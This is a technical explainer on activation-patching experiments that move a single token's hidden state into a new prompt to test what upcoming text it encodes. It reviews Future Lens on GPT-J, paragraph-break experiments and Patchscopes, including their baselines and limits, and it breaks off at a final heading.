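# Moving one token's hidden state into a new prompt to see what upcoming text it carries

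## How a single hidden state is moved, and what the result can show

Before a large language model produces each small piece of text, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers. Some interpretability experiments test whether these numbers carry information about text the model has yet to write. The experimenter copies the numbers from a single point in one text, often the line break before a new paragraph, into a run of the model on an unrelated or almost empty prompt, and lets the model continue from there. If the continuation resembles what the model would have written after the original text, the copied numbers carried some information about what was coming next in the original.

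*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to look for future text by moving a hidden state into a new prompt. It looked for the next four tokens in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the line break before a paragraph carries that paragraph's topic in Google's Gemma 2 9B.

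### What a language model computes

A model first splits text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. The double newline between two paragraphs often forms a single token, the paragraph-break token, but the Llama 3 models merge a full stop and the double newline after it into one token. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary (50,400 in GPT-J) a probability of coming next, and a decoding rule picks one. The simplest rule takes the most probable token. Other rules draw at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less probable tokens. The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation.

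Inside the model, each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. In GPT-J the vector has 4,096 entries and the stack has 28 layers. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out the arithmetic of a layer. An attention step computes, for each position in the text, a weighted mixture of information from the vectors at that position and at all earlier ones. A feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector by itself. Each step adds its result to the vector it started from:

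$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention update} + \text{feed-forward update}$$

A token's hidden state at layer $\ell$ is the vector $h^{(\ell)}$ it has after that layer. Each layer only adds to this vector, so the hidden state is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. The usual reference for this view of the model is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

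Information moves between positions only through attention, and only from earlier positions to later ones. To predict the next token, the model converts only the final-layer state at the last position into probabilities. A hidden state therefore contributes to the prediction at its own position, and every later position can use it through attention. This second use lets a state affect text far beyond the next token.

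### The transplant, step by step

In an invented example, someone asks a model for one paragraph about baking rye bread and a second about lighthouses. The model writes the bread paragraph, produces a paragraph break, and would continue with "Lighthouses have guided ships past dangerous coasts for centuries". The experiment tests how much of the lighthouse paragraph one can recover from the paragraph-break token's hidden state alone.

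1. Run the model on the request and the bread paragraph, up to and including the paragraph break, and save the hidden state at that last token. This is the original run. The lighthouse paragraph that the model writes next is the target.
2. Start a second run of the model, the receiving run, on a neutral prompt. In the paragraph experiments this prompt consists of a marker for the beginning of a text and a double newline, with nothing about bread or lighthouses in it.
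3. At the double newline of the receiving run, overwrite the hidden state with the saved one, at one chosen layer or at every layer.
4. Let the model generate. It picks a first new token, appends it and carries on, with the overwritten state still in place behind the growing text.
5. Compare the new text with the target.

Pal and colleagues write the intervention compactly. If $G$ is the model, $x$ the original text with $T$ tokens and $c$ the receiving prompt with $M$ tokens, the transplant at layer $\ell$ yields the prediction

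$$\hat{y}_M = G(c \;\|\; h^{\ell}_M := h^{\ell}_T)$$

that is, the model's output on $c$ when the state at the last position of $c$ takes the value saved from the last position of $x$. For later tokens their equations append the original run's own continuation to both runs and compare the predictions at each step, so a prediction two or three tokens ahead rests on the transplanted state together with the true tokens in between. In the paragraph experiments the receiving run continues from whatever it has generated itself. That is a harder test in one respect, since an early wrong turn stays in the text and the model builds on it.

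Interpretability researchers call the general technique activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes its ordinary form, in which the two prompts differ in one chosen respect. For example, an experimenter might use "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in" to find which internal states carry the difference between Paris and Rome. With a neutral prompt, the two runs differ in nearly everything. That suits an open question such as "what is in this state?", but it gives up the tight control of a matched pair.

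The transplanted state affects the new text in two ways. It directly determines only the first new token, because it then sits at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. From the second token on, the last position holds newly generated text, so the transplanted state can contribute only through attention. *BOS Summary* (2026) makes practical use of the attention route by altering the state of the first token in the sequence at one selected layer. The change passes through the later layers and remains accessible to all the tokens the model generates afterwards.

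The transplanted state can also affect later text indirectly, through the first new token, which stays in the context and influences everything the model writes after it. If that token is "Lighthouses", the rest of the paragraph will be about lighthouses even if the model never attends to the transplanted state again.

### One layer or every layer

Suppose the experimenter overwrites the state after layer 14 of GPT-J's 28. Through layer 14, the receiving run's paragraph break keeps its neutral vectors, so new tokens that attend to it get no information about lighthouses. From layer 15 upwards, they get information from the transplanted vector and from what the upper layers compute from it. Those layers also mix in information from the receiving prompt, so the outcome depends partly on a context unrelated to the original text.

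The second route is closed at the last layer because no attention step follows that layer, so a final-layer state can influence the text only through the next token. The results of Pal and colleagues are consistent with this. They predicted the next token most accurately from the last layer and the tokens after it most accurately from the middle layers.

Overwriting every layer gives later tokens far more to draw on. Attention at each layer reads the saved vector for that layer, so the paragraph-break token gives the new text much the same information as it did in the original run. In a model of GPT-J's size, this means 28 vectors of 4,096 numbers instead of one. The drawback is that the set includes the final layer, and with it the next-token prediction. Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to "effectively telling the model what the next token is". In the invented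 example, the receiving run would almost certainly open with "Lighthouses", and a model could write a plausible paragraph on the subject from little more than that word.

A later experiment measured the size of this giveaway. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) combined lower-layer states from a text about to turn to one topic with upper-layer states from a text about to turn to another, and moved the boundary between them through a 42-layer model. Swapping the output layer alone shifted the similarity between the generated text and the two reference paragraphs by about 0.1, which they attributed to the first generated token. The figure is rough because the test used only one pair of topics.

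Transplanting the hidden state from one middle layer avoids handing over the finished prediction, but the upper layers may well compute the same next token from it. A fair test has to allow for the first token in either case, mostly by choosing the right comparisons.

### What to compare the output with

The weakest baseline is the neutral prompt without a transplant. Given only a double newline, the model can write about anything, so its text shows how much resemblance to the target arises by chance. If text generated with a transplant resembles the target no more than the baseline text does, the transplant has recovered nothing measurable.

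Beating that baseline proves little, because a single well-chosen word would also do so. The revealed-token baseline therefore gives the model the neutral prompt plus the first $k$ real tokens of the target paragraph and lets it continue with no transplant. The papers call this "neutral-k" or "cheat-k". With $k=1$, it matches the advantage that an all-layer transplant gets from the first token, so a transplant that beats it carries information beyond that token. Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues used $k$ up to 2, and the *ParaScopes* experiments used 1, 5 and 10, excluding cases where the revealed tokens made up more than half of the paragraph.

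How much a revealed token helps depends on the text. The forum post on *ParaScopes* works through a section that opens with the bold title "Simple Recipe for an Organic One-Pot Pumpkin Soup". Revealing one token gives the model only the two asterisks that begin the bold type, and revealing five adds "Simple Recipe for an", which still doesn't mention soup. In the lighthouse example, the first token or two would give away the topic. A baseline that always reveals $k$ tokens therefore averages over very easy and very hard cases, and texts whose first word names their subject make the baseline look strong at small $k$.

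The baseline also levels off as more tokens are revealed. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues found that ten revealed tokens let the model infer most of what it was going to write, and that revealing more than about twenty, even a hundred, made no substantial difference. If a transplant scores the same as the five-token baseline, the state was about as useful to the model as five tokens of real text, by that measure and on that set of texts. A matching score does not show that the state specified those five tokens, or that its influence ended after the fifth.

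The highest reference score comes from regeneration, in which the model receives the full original context and writes the paragraph again. Random sampling makes the second version differ from the first even with the full context, so this is the best score one can reasonably expect. Every such study should also include a control that inserts an unrelated state. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining patching with such controls. Here, the unrelated state would come from a paragraph break in a text about to turn to volcanoes. If that state also produced text about lighthouses, something other than its content would be causing the result.

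All these comparisons need a measure of how alike two texts are. Pal and colleagues could check for exact tokens, since they looked only a few tokens ahead. Whole paragraphs need a looser measure, because two good paragraphs on the same subject may share few phrases. The usual choice is embedding similarity. A separate model, trained to place texts of similar meaning close together, turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

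$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated texts. Some papers report cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, so lower is better.

Raw similarity scores mean little without the scores for a blank prompt (the floor) and for regeneration (the ceiling). With one embedding model, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.20 for the blank prompt and 0.82 for regeneration. Their all-layer transplant scored 0.43 with that embedding model and 0.33 with another, while regeneration scored 0.82 with both, so scores from different embedding models are not directly comparable. They also note that embedding models give too much weight to the first few tokens of a text. This bias favors the all-layer transplant, which has a built-in advantage at the opening. Revealed-token baselines also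 benefit, but the neutral prompt does not. As a cross-check, the researchers had a language model grade each pair of texts against a written rubric, with separate scores for matters such as subject and detail.

### What a match or a miss implies

If the receiving run writes a good lighthouse paragraph and beats the one-token baseline, the state was sufficient, in that prompt and for that model, to bring out some of the target's content. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this conclusion is limited. It does not show that the state is necessary, or that it is the only place that holds the information. In the original run, the request for a lighthouse paragraph is still in the context and attention can reach it directly, so the model might write the same paragraph even if the paragraph-break state held nothing about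 lighthouses.

The reverse experiment tests for necessity by putting a foreign state into the original run and checking whether the lighthouse paragraph disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things and often give different results. When either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, disrupting only one changes nothing, although each would pass the sufficiency test.

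A second reservation is that attention may simply have copied the topic of lighthouses from the request into the paragraph-break state. That would still be information about upcoming text, but it wouldn't show that the model had computed what the paragraph will argue. The abrupt change of topic helps identify content left over from the previous paragraph, because any trace of bread in the output must come from there. Text that stays on one subject lacks this signal, and Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues concede that it becomes hard to separate what the model retains from earlier sections from what it holds about the next. Specific details can also mislead. If both paragraphs mention the lighthouse at Alexandria, the cause may be that the model nearly always mentions it when the subject is lighthouses. The revealed-token baseline catches some of this, since its output reflects the same tendency.

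Whether a successful transplant shows planning depends on how planning is defined. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues use a deliberately minimal definition, under which a model plans at a given scale if information about content at that scale can be decoded from its internal states before it generates that content. A successful transplant meets that standard. Joshi and colleagues point out that a model may not use the information that can be decoded from its states. Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* gives an example. In three families of models, a simple trained classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the states at a line break, but patching showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information.

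We can conclude much less from a failed transplant than from a successful one. The lighthouse content may be spread over several positions, such as the paragraph break and the last words of the bread paragraph, so that no single state is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a circuit that needs two inputs, where restoring either one alone has no visible effect. The model may also be unable to read the state in its new context. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists incompatibility between the inserted value and the receiving context among the standard reasons for a patch to fail, and a neutral prompt of two tokens is very different from the original context.

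Pal and colleagues make the same allowance, and suggest that in such cases the information may just be less prominent. To bring it out, they use a learned prompt, replacing the words of the receiving prompt with vectors trained so that the transplanted state reproduces the original run's predictions as closely as possible. This can recover content that an ordinary prompt misses, but it has a weakness that an untrained transplant largely avoids. Training can pick up correlations, and a sufficiently flexible decoder might infer a likely continuation from a state that holds only a hint of the topic.

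## Future Lens: the next four tokens from one state of GPT-J

Koyena Pal, the first author of *Future Lens*, came to the question while studying memorised text. In *Opening AI's Black Box*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Pal and her adviser, David Bau of Northeastern University, she said that a model given the first few tokens of a software licence often reproduces the next eleven or twenty exactly as they appear in its training data. She then wondered about shorter phrases that people treat as one unit, such as "New York City", and whether the hidden state already holds "York" and "City" when the model is about to write "New". She stayed with GPT-J because she was already using it for the memorisation project and it ran on a single graphics processor.

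The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by the blogger nostalgebraist, reads a model's guess at the next token from its intermediate states. It converts the state after any layer directly into token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers, so one can see how the guess changes from layer to layer. It gives no information about the token after that. Pal and colleagues tried to read that later token and the two following it from the same single state.

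### Madison Square Garden in a generic request

Their illustration starts from the text "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New", "York" and "City". The original run supplies the hidden state of the last token, "in", after some layer $\ell$. The receiving run contains the words "Please, tell me something about", and nothing in them points to New York. The experimenter overwrites the state of "about" at the same layer:

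$$\hat{y}_M = G(\text{Please, tell me something about} \;\|\; h^{\ell}_{\text{about}} := h^{\ell}_{\text{in}})$$

If "New" comes out as the most probable token, the state carried the next token. That much is unremarkable, since training pushes GPT-J to predict the next token at every position. The test of interest concerns "York". For this Pal and colleagues append the original run's own next token to the request, with the transplanted state still in place:

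$$\hat{y}_{M+1} = G(\text{Please, tell me something about New} \;\|\; h^{\ell}_{\text{about}} := h^{\ell}_{\text{in}})$$

They compare this prediction with what GPT-J predicts after "Madison Square Garden is located in New". For "City", both runs contain "New York".

In the Future Lens results, $N$ is the number of appended tokens. The target is "New" at $N=0$, "York" at $N=1$, "City" at $N=2$, and whatever GPT-J writes after that at $N=3$. The $N=1$ target is two places after the token whose state the experimenter saved, so $N=1$ is the first case that tests for anything beyond ordinary next-token prediction.

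The example also shows why the appended tokens matter. A model with no knowledge of Madison Square Garden could easily continue "tell me something about New York" with "City". Predicting "York" after "New" is harder, because "Jersey", "Zealand" and "Orleans" are also plausible, but word statistics still favour a few candidates.

### Four ways to read a state

Pal and colleagues compared four procedures for turning a saved state into a prediction. Two of them involve no transplant. Each is a linear model, in essence a single trained matrix that multiplies the 4,096 numbers of the state. One version outputs a score for each of GPT-J's 50,400 tokens directly:

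$$\hat{y}_{T+N} = \text{softmax}(g_\theta(h^{\ell}_T))$$

Softmax turns scores into probabilities. The matrix in this version has about 206 million entries. The other version predicts the final-layer hidden state that GPT-J will have $N$ positions later, $\hat{h}^{L}_{T+N} = f_\theta(h^{\ell}_T)$, and passes it through GPT-J's own output step. Its matrix has about 17 million entries. Pal and colleagues trained a separate matrix for each of the 28 layers and each value of $N$. Both versions take only the saved state as input, with no appended tokens.

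The third procedure transplants the saved state into a fixed prompt, and Pal and colleagues tried four prompts written in ordinary words. The first is a greeting with a polite request to hear more about something. The second introduces the "multi-tokens" that are present, and the third introduces a list of the concepts in the hidden state. The fourth follows a marker for the end of a document and introduces a concept that the state is supposed to describe. The first two end with an opening quotation mark and the third with an opening bracket. The saved state overwrites that last token, just before the model would write the quoted or listed text.

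The learned prompt replaces the words with ten vectors of 4,096 numbers each, 40,960 numbers in all, which need not correspond to any real tokens. Training adjusts these numbers and leaves GPT-J's own weights frozen. The saved state goes into the last position of the prompt at layer $\ell$, and training minimises

$$\text{KL}(\hat{y}_{M+N} \,;\, y_{T+N})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the receiving run's distribution over the 50,400 tokens with the original run's. Because the target is the whole distribution, the prompt also learns from the probabilities of GPT-J's second and third most likely tokens. Each layer has its own learned prompt. For the main results, Pal and colleagues trained all of these prompts on $N=1$ and reused them for every other distance.

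### The test positions

All the text came from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte collection GPT-J was trained on. Pal and colleagues sampled 100,000 positions to train the linear models and used 10,000 of those for the learned prompts. They tested on another 1,000 positions, with 535 tokens of preceding text on average. They kept a position only if GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

Future Lens scores readings by their agreement with GPT-J. At the strictest setting, a reading is correct when its most probable token matches GPT-J's most probable token given the full original context. A second measure, surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability GPT-J assigns to the reading's top token. Lower is better, and a wrong token that is fairly likely under GPT-J scores better than a very unlikely one.

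The accuracies below are each reader's best at any layer, in per cent. The published table has four values per row but only three column labels. The abstract's claim of "more than 48% accuracy" for later tokens matches the table only if the unlabelled first value is for $N=0$.

| Reader | Sees besides the state | N=0 | N=1 | N=2 | N=3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | N appended tokens | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
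| Fixed prompts | N appended tokens | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear, predicting the final state | nothing | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear, predicting the token | nothing | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Bigram counts | – | – | 20.1 | – | – |

For each token, the bigram baseline predicts the token that most often followed it in 900,000 documents from the Pile. It uses no neural network, and its accuracy was 20.1% at $N=1$.

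### Whether the reader sees the true tokens in between

Pal and colleagues append the true earlier tokens both when they train the learned prompt and when they test it. Pal confirmed this for $N=2$ and $N=3$ when Nathan Labenz, the host of Cognitive Revolution, asked why the fixed prompts do better on more distant tokens. She said they give the model the correct earlier tokens because a model that gets one wrong will almost certainly get the following ones wrong too.

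The 46.9% at $N=3$ is the accuracy on the fourth token when the model already has the first three. Pal and colleagues do not report the share of four-token phrases that the learned prompt recovers from the state alone. If correct predictions at the four distances were independent, multiplying the accuracies would give a share of roughly one in ten. Correct predictions probably cluster in stock phrases, which would make the real share higher.

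The rise in the fixed prompts' scores, from 20.8% to 30.0% to 36.5%, is therefore weak evidence about what the state contains. Each step adds a real token of the target text, and GPT-J is a good enough language model to make much use of two or three real tokens. The linear readers don't receive these tokens, and their accuracy falls from 29.2% to 19.0% to 15.8%. That decline probably better shows how quickly the directly readable information fades with distance.

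*Future Lens* has no baseline to compare the prompts with at $N=2$ and $N=3$. Pal said in the interview that the matching baselines would have been trigram and four-gram counts, which predict a token from the two or three before it, and that these were too large to compute at the time. Her remark also helps clarify which token the bigram baseline uses. If it predicted "York" from "in", skipping "New", the later distances would have needed only more tables of pairs. The need for longer n-grams as $N$ grows fits a baseline that uses exactly the appended tokens, which at $N=1$ means "New". On that reading, it serves the same purpose as the revealed-token baseline in the paragraph experiments, but uses a table of counts instead of the model.

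### The fixed prompts add almost nothing

At $N=1$ the best fixed prompt at its best layer scored 20.8%, against 20.1% for the counts. With 1,000 test positions, the sampling error on either figure is more than one point, so the two are indistinguishable. In Pal and colleagues' breakdown by token type at layer 14, the fixed prompts score 21.8% when the saved state comes from a token shorter than four characters and 18.0% when it comes from a longer one. Weighted by how often each type occurs in the test set, these scores average about 20.2%, again close to the counts.

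Labenz noted that the fixed-prompt curve falls more or less steadily from the early layers to the late ones. If the transplant conveyed what GPT-J had computed about the coming text, we would expect the score to rise as the state passed through more layers. The steady fall seems more consistent with a receiving run that relies on the appended tokens and does slightly worse as the inserted vector becomes more foreign. Bau compared the intervention to sticking probes into someone's brain at random, and said that they had tried a number of prompts and that the published figure was the best of them. Pal had also tried minimal prompts, such as a full stop and an opening bracket, without success.

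At $N=1$, the fixed prompts are less accurate than the linear model that predicts the final state, but they have lower average surprisal (8.8 against 14.1). Even when a fixed prompt's guess is wrong, GPT-J assigns it a higher probability, presumably because the guess comes from a complete language model that has just processed "New" and continues it grammatically. The learned prompt's average surprisal is 4.5.

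The main evidence that the state carries future information is therefore the learned prompt result, with support from the linear models. The linear result deserves more attention than it gets. Without any appended token, a single matrix correctly predicts the token two places ahead 29.2% of the time, nine percentage points above a baseline that is probably given the token in between.

### What ten trained vectors can and cannot supply

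The learned prompt scores 48.4% and the fixed prompts score 20.8%, with the same hidden states, frozen model and appended token. The whole difference comes from the learned prompt's ten vectors, so the obvious worry is that those vectors contain the answers.

The ten vectors at a given layer are identical for all 1,000 test positions, so they cannot distinguish a text about Madison Square Garden from one about tax law. They were fitted on different positions from those used for testing, and they contain 40,960 numbers, about 1/400 as many as the smaller linear matrix. The information that makes the prediction "York" in one case and "Angeles" in another must come from the saved state or the appended token.

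The vectors can hold only what is common to all positions: the general patterns of text in the Pile, the sort of token GPT-J tends to choose, and, most importantly, a setting that makes the upper layers use the inserted state. The bigram baseline already captures most of the first two. A model given only "New" can do little better than guess the token that most often follows it, however well its prompt is tuned. It might do a few points better, because the target is GPT-J's own choice at selected positions, while the bigram counts come from the Pile as a whole. A learned prompt paired with a useless state would probably score somewhat above 20%, well short of 48%.

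Pal and colleagues did not test the learned prompt and appended token with a state from an unrelated text, which would settle this. The state's contribution is therefore an estimate, and 28 points is likely too high for a second reason as well. The state of "in" carries the identity of that token, so together with the appended "New" it supplies at least the two words "in New". The baseline that uses only those two words is a trigram count, which would beat the bigram count by some margin.

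The layer curve partly makes up for the missing control. After layer 1, the state holds the token itself and the result of one round of attention. Labenz described the learned-prompt curve as rising from there to the middle of the network, and Pal and colleagues place its peak at layer 14 of 28. The prompts at all layers have the same size and training, so the rise must come from what layers 2 to 14 add to the state, which is information drawn from the surrounding text.

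The fall after layer 14 is harder to interpret. Bau took it as a sign that the late layers erase information to make room for the immediate prediction. A simpler possibility is that the information is still there but the model has too few layers left to use it, since later tokens have only four layers in which to attend to a state inserted at layer 24. The linear models don't depend on the remaining layers, and Labenz described their curves as roughly flat and climbing slightly. That favours the simpler explanation, though only for the information that a linear model can recover.

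The upper layers of the receiving run may still be working out the answer. Bau holds a similar view. He doubts that the state spells out a phrase and thinks of it as "more like a pointer", a compact vector that the model has to look up in its weights. The learned prompt would then trigger a lookup GPT-J could already perform. If so, the state of "in" might contain only something like *Madison Square Garden, location wanted*, and layers 15 to 28 would supply "New York City" from GPT-J's stored knowledge. A correct prediction at $N=1$ can't distinguish this from a state that already contains "York". The difference matters for how far ahead a model computes, because in the pointer case the state holds facts about the text so far, and the upcoming text follows from them.

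Prompts trained on $N=1$ also did well at $N=2$ and $N=3$, which Pal and colleagues call surprising, while prompts trained on the other distances did poorly at $N=1$. A prompt that had picked up correlations peculiar to the second token should have transferred badly, so the transfer supports Bau's comparison of the prompt to a key. When Pal tried to translate the trained vectors back into words, she got gibberish, so no one could have written this prompt by hand. A failed transplant into an ordinary prompt is therefore weak evidence that a state lacks information about upcoming tokens. The same states that did no better than bigram accuracy with four English prompts reached more than twice that accuracy with ten trained vectors.

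### Predictable positions

Pal and colleagues kept only the positions where GPT-J got the next token right. This simplified the analysis, but it also made good scores easier to reach. The filter removes many of the places where a text could go several ways, such as the start of a sentence or the choice of an unusual noun. It keeps places where the next token was nearly settled, and often the token after it is nearly settled too. Some of these later tokens only complete a word or add punctuation. Of the tokens that GPT-J produced at $N=1$ in the test set, 64.3% are shorter than four characters, 17.3% are punctuation, and 18.1% are lower-case pieces without a leading space, usually the ends of words.

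The accuracy also depends heavily on the model's confidence. At $N=1$ the learned prompt was right in 26% of cases when confidence was below 30%, in 57% when it was between 30% and 60%, in 77% between 60% and 90%, and in 95% above that. Pal and colleagues recommend using confidence as a guide to when the readings deserve trust, which is sensible advice for a diagnostic tool. The overall accuracy of 48.4% therefore depends on how many positions fall in each group. If the four groups cover the same positions as that overall figure, at least a quarter of the positions must be in the lowest group, even after the filter removed GPT-J's mistakes. On unselected text the share of low-confidence positions would be larger and the average accuracy lower, by an amount no one has measured.

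The bigram baseline was scored on the same positions as the learned prompt, so the gap between them holds for text of this kind. The gap is less certain to hold for other text, especially at paragraph breaks. Many different words can open a paragraph, so GPT-J will often predict the wrong one, and the filter discards the positions where it does.

Pal and colleagues also checked whether the results come mostly from names like "New York City", the sort of phrase the study began with. When GPT-J was predicting a named entity of several tokens, accuracies were 44%, 42% and 37% for $N=1$, 2 and 3, similar to the overall figures or a little below them. They conclude that future information is present broadly and not only in long names. The accuracies support this conclusion, but the state could still add more information for names than for other text, because the second token of a name may be much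 harder to guess from the first than the second half of an ordinary word. There is no baseline for names alone to test this.

The learned prompt's score depends on the type of token the saved state belongs to. At layer 14 and $N=1$, it scores 52.1% for tokens of four or more characters and 51.9% for lower-case tokens that begin a word, but only 33.3% for numbers and 32.5% for lower-case fragments inside a word. Pal and colleagues write that it beats the linear models on every type, but their figures contain one exception. On upper-case tokens with no leading space, it scores 23.3%, while the linear models score 29.2% and 26.3%. This type makes up 2.4% of the test set, about 24 positions, so neither the exception nor the fixed prompts' score of 0.0% on it means much.

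### Marty McFly from

The Future Lens tool applies the learned prompt to every state in a text and shows the results in a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell shows the four tokens that its state yields, and darker cells mark higher confidence. Pal said in the interview that the tool uses the learned prompt that had worked best for all layers, instead of a separate one for each.

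The published example is "Marty McFly from", which GPT-J splits into "Mart", "y", "Mc", "Fly" and "from". In the column for "from", the next token predicted from the early layers is a place, such as Oklahoma, Austria, Australia or England, which fits the word "from" but not the character. From about layer 7, the tokens after the place name begin to refer to a movie. At layer 13, the cell shows "Boston", then "movie", then an opening quotation mark and "Back". It shows "movie Back to the" at layer 17 and "Back to the Future" at layer 25. By layer 28, the next token is still "Back", but the tokens after it no longer form the rest of the title.

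In *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State*, the web page that accompanies their paper, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) take this as a sign that the model already has the whole title when it reads "from". The column supports a weaker claim, that the state at "from" identifies the film and a reader with GPT-J's knowledge can recover the title from it. The pointer reading fits the column just as well, since anyone who knows that the subject is Marty McFly and a film can supply the other four words.

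In the neighbouring column, for "Fly", the last three of the four tokens are "Marty McFly" from layer 10 to layer 24, after an opening such as "movie" or "arrives". GPT-J had just read that name, and an immediate repeat is an unlikely continuation. The learned prompt seems here to be extracting what the state holds about the text so far, which then appears as a prediction. The output does not distinguish these cells from ones that show a real prediction, and the accuracy figures, averaged over a thousand positions, do not show how often this happens.

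The column for "y", the end of "Marty", contains the clearest forward guess in the grid. GPT-J has processed only the first name, yet "Donough" appears directly after the first predicted token in the cells from layer 10 to layer 19, and the cells at layers 17 and 18 show "McDonough". "Donough" disappears from layer 20 onwards. The surname is wrong for this text but plausible, and it can't be left over from the context because no surname appeared before this point.

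### One model and four tokens

Pal and colleagues ran the study only on GPT-J, mostly on English text, and stopped at the fourth token. They say it is still an open question how many upcoming tokens a single state carries information about. Labenz suggested that larger models would give higher scores because their middle layers might be more orderly. Pal was inclined to agree, but Bau said they didn't know and wanted more experiments before anyone claimed this.

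The later Patchscopes framework lets the receiving prompt, and even the receiving model, vary. This is a natural response to the results in Future Lens, where four English prompts failed and ten trained vectors succeeded. By contrast, the experiments on paragraph breaks in Gemma 2 9B used a neutral prompt, with no appended tokens and no filter for predictable positions.

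## Patchscopes: what the receiving prompt and model contribute

Transplanting GPT-J hidden states into a learned prompt predicted upcoming tokens far better than putting the same states into ordinary English prompts did, so much of what a transplant reveals depends on the receiving run. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) divides that run into parts that an experimenter can choose separately.

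### The parts of a transplant

A text $S$, a position $i$ in it, a model $\mathcal{M}$ and a layer $\ell$ together pick out one hidden state. On the receiving side, the experimenter chooses a prompt $T$, a position $i^*$, a model $\mathcal{M}^*$ and a layer $\ell^*$, as well as a mapping $f$ that can change the vector on the way:

$$\bar{h}^{\ell^*}_{i^*} \leftarrow f(h^{\ell}_i)$$

The simplest mapping copies the vector unchanged. If $\mathcal{M}^*$ is a different model, the experimenter usually has to learn a mapping, such as an affine one (multiply by a matrix, then add a constant vector), because two models don't represent the same content with the same numbers.

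Several older methods are particular settings of these parts. The logit lens moves the vector unchanged into the last layer, where the receiving prompt makes no difference. The tuned lens does the same with a learned affine mapping. Future Lens uses the same model and the same layer on both sides, and its receiving prompt is either a fixed English phrase or a learned prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also list a linear mapping for Future Lens in their summary of configurations, but that fits the separate linear readers better than the transplants, in which Pal and colleagues copied the state unchanged. The paragraph experiments use another setting, moving the states of many layers at once into a bare double-newline prompt.

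Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that a successful transplant doesn't prove that the state contains all the decoded information. After the move, no more information can enter from the original text, but the layers above $\ell^*$ can add information from the receiving model's own weights. A success therefore shows only that the information can be decoded from the state with the help of those layers.

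### A prompt that repeats tokens

The next-token experiment in Patchscopes measured how early in its layers a model settles on the next token. It tested LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B on text from the Pile, with 10,000 samples for fitting the tuned lens and 2,000 for testing. The researchers cut each sample off at a random point.

The receiving prompt is a short series of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, and then one final token. This pattern encourages the model to repeat whatever comes last. The experimenter replaces the final token's hidden state with the one from the same layer of the original run, then reads the model's prediction at that position. The test for a correct prediction is the same one Future Lens used at $N=0$.

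All the methods did poorly in the first ten layers, where the repetition prompt was about as good as the logit lens and the tuned lens was slightly ahead. From layer 10 upwards, the repetition prompt beat both in all four models, with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. The paper does not specify the baseline for that figure, but it is almost certainly a relative gain rather than percentage points, so at best the repetition prompt scored nearly twice as high as a baseline.

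Some of this gain comes from the receiving model, which finishes the calculation by running the remaining layers on the transplanted state. The logit lens skips those layers. The finding still shows that by the middle layers one state is often enough to complete the next-token prediction without further access to the original text, but it doesn't show whether the state also carries information about the token after that.

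A smaller test on LLaMA2 is more relevant to the paragraph experiments. Receiving prompts built from five random series of tokens gave similar results, especially in the upper layers. A prompt of padding followed by a single token, with the state placed at its original position, was less effective overall. That prompt is almost as empty as a bare double newline, so tests with a near-empty receiving prompt may underestimate what a state carries, even for the next token.

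### Descriptions of Diana and of the letter x

To get longer output, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt with three names, each followed by a short description, and then a placeholder "x". They replaced the hidden state of "x" with that of the last token of another name. With "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, states from layers 1 and 2 gave "Country in the United Kingdom". Layer 5 gave the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales, and layer 6 gave Diana herself, with the dates 1961–1997 and her marriage to Prince Charles.

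The progression from Wales to a particular woman almost certainly reflects the state, which takes in more of the name at each layer. The dates could come from Vicuna's weights, as the film title could in the Marty McFly example. The experiments with two models point the same way. States from Vicuna 7B generally produced descriptions closer to Wikipedia's when the receiving model was Vicuna 13B than when it was the 7B model itself. The states were the same, so the larger model must have contributed the improvement. (Among the Pythia models the smaller one wrote the better descriptions, so the researchers expected no such gain there.)

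The receiving prompt can also leak into the output. With "Paris Hilton", Vicuna's descriptions changed from a pasta to Hilton Hotels to the socialite by layer 6, but from layer 7 onwards it described "x" as a placeholder for a variable. Below the transplant layer, the position still holds the vectors of the letter "x", and every newly generated token can attend to them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination and suggest transplanting at several layers at once to reduce it. It affects only output longer than one token, so it matters much more for whole paragraphs than for next-token tests.

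### Correct answers without the state

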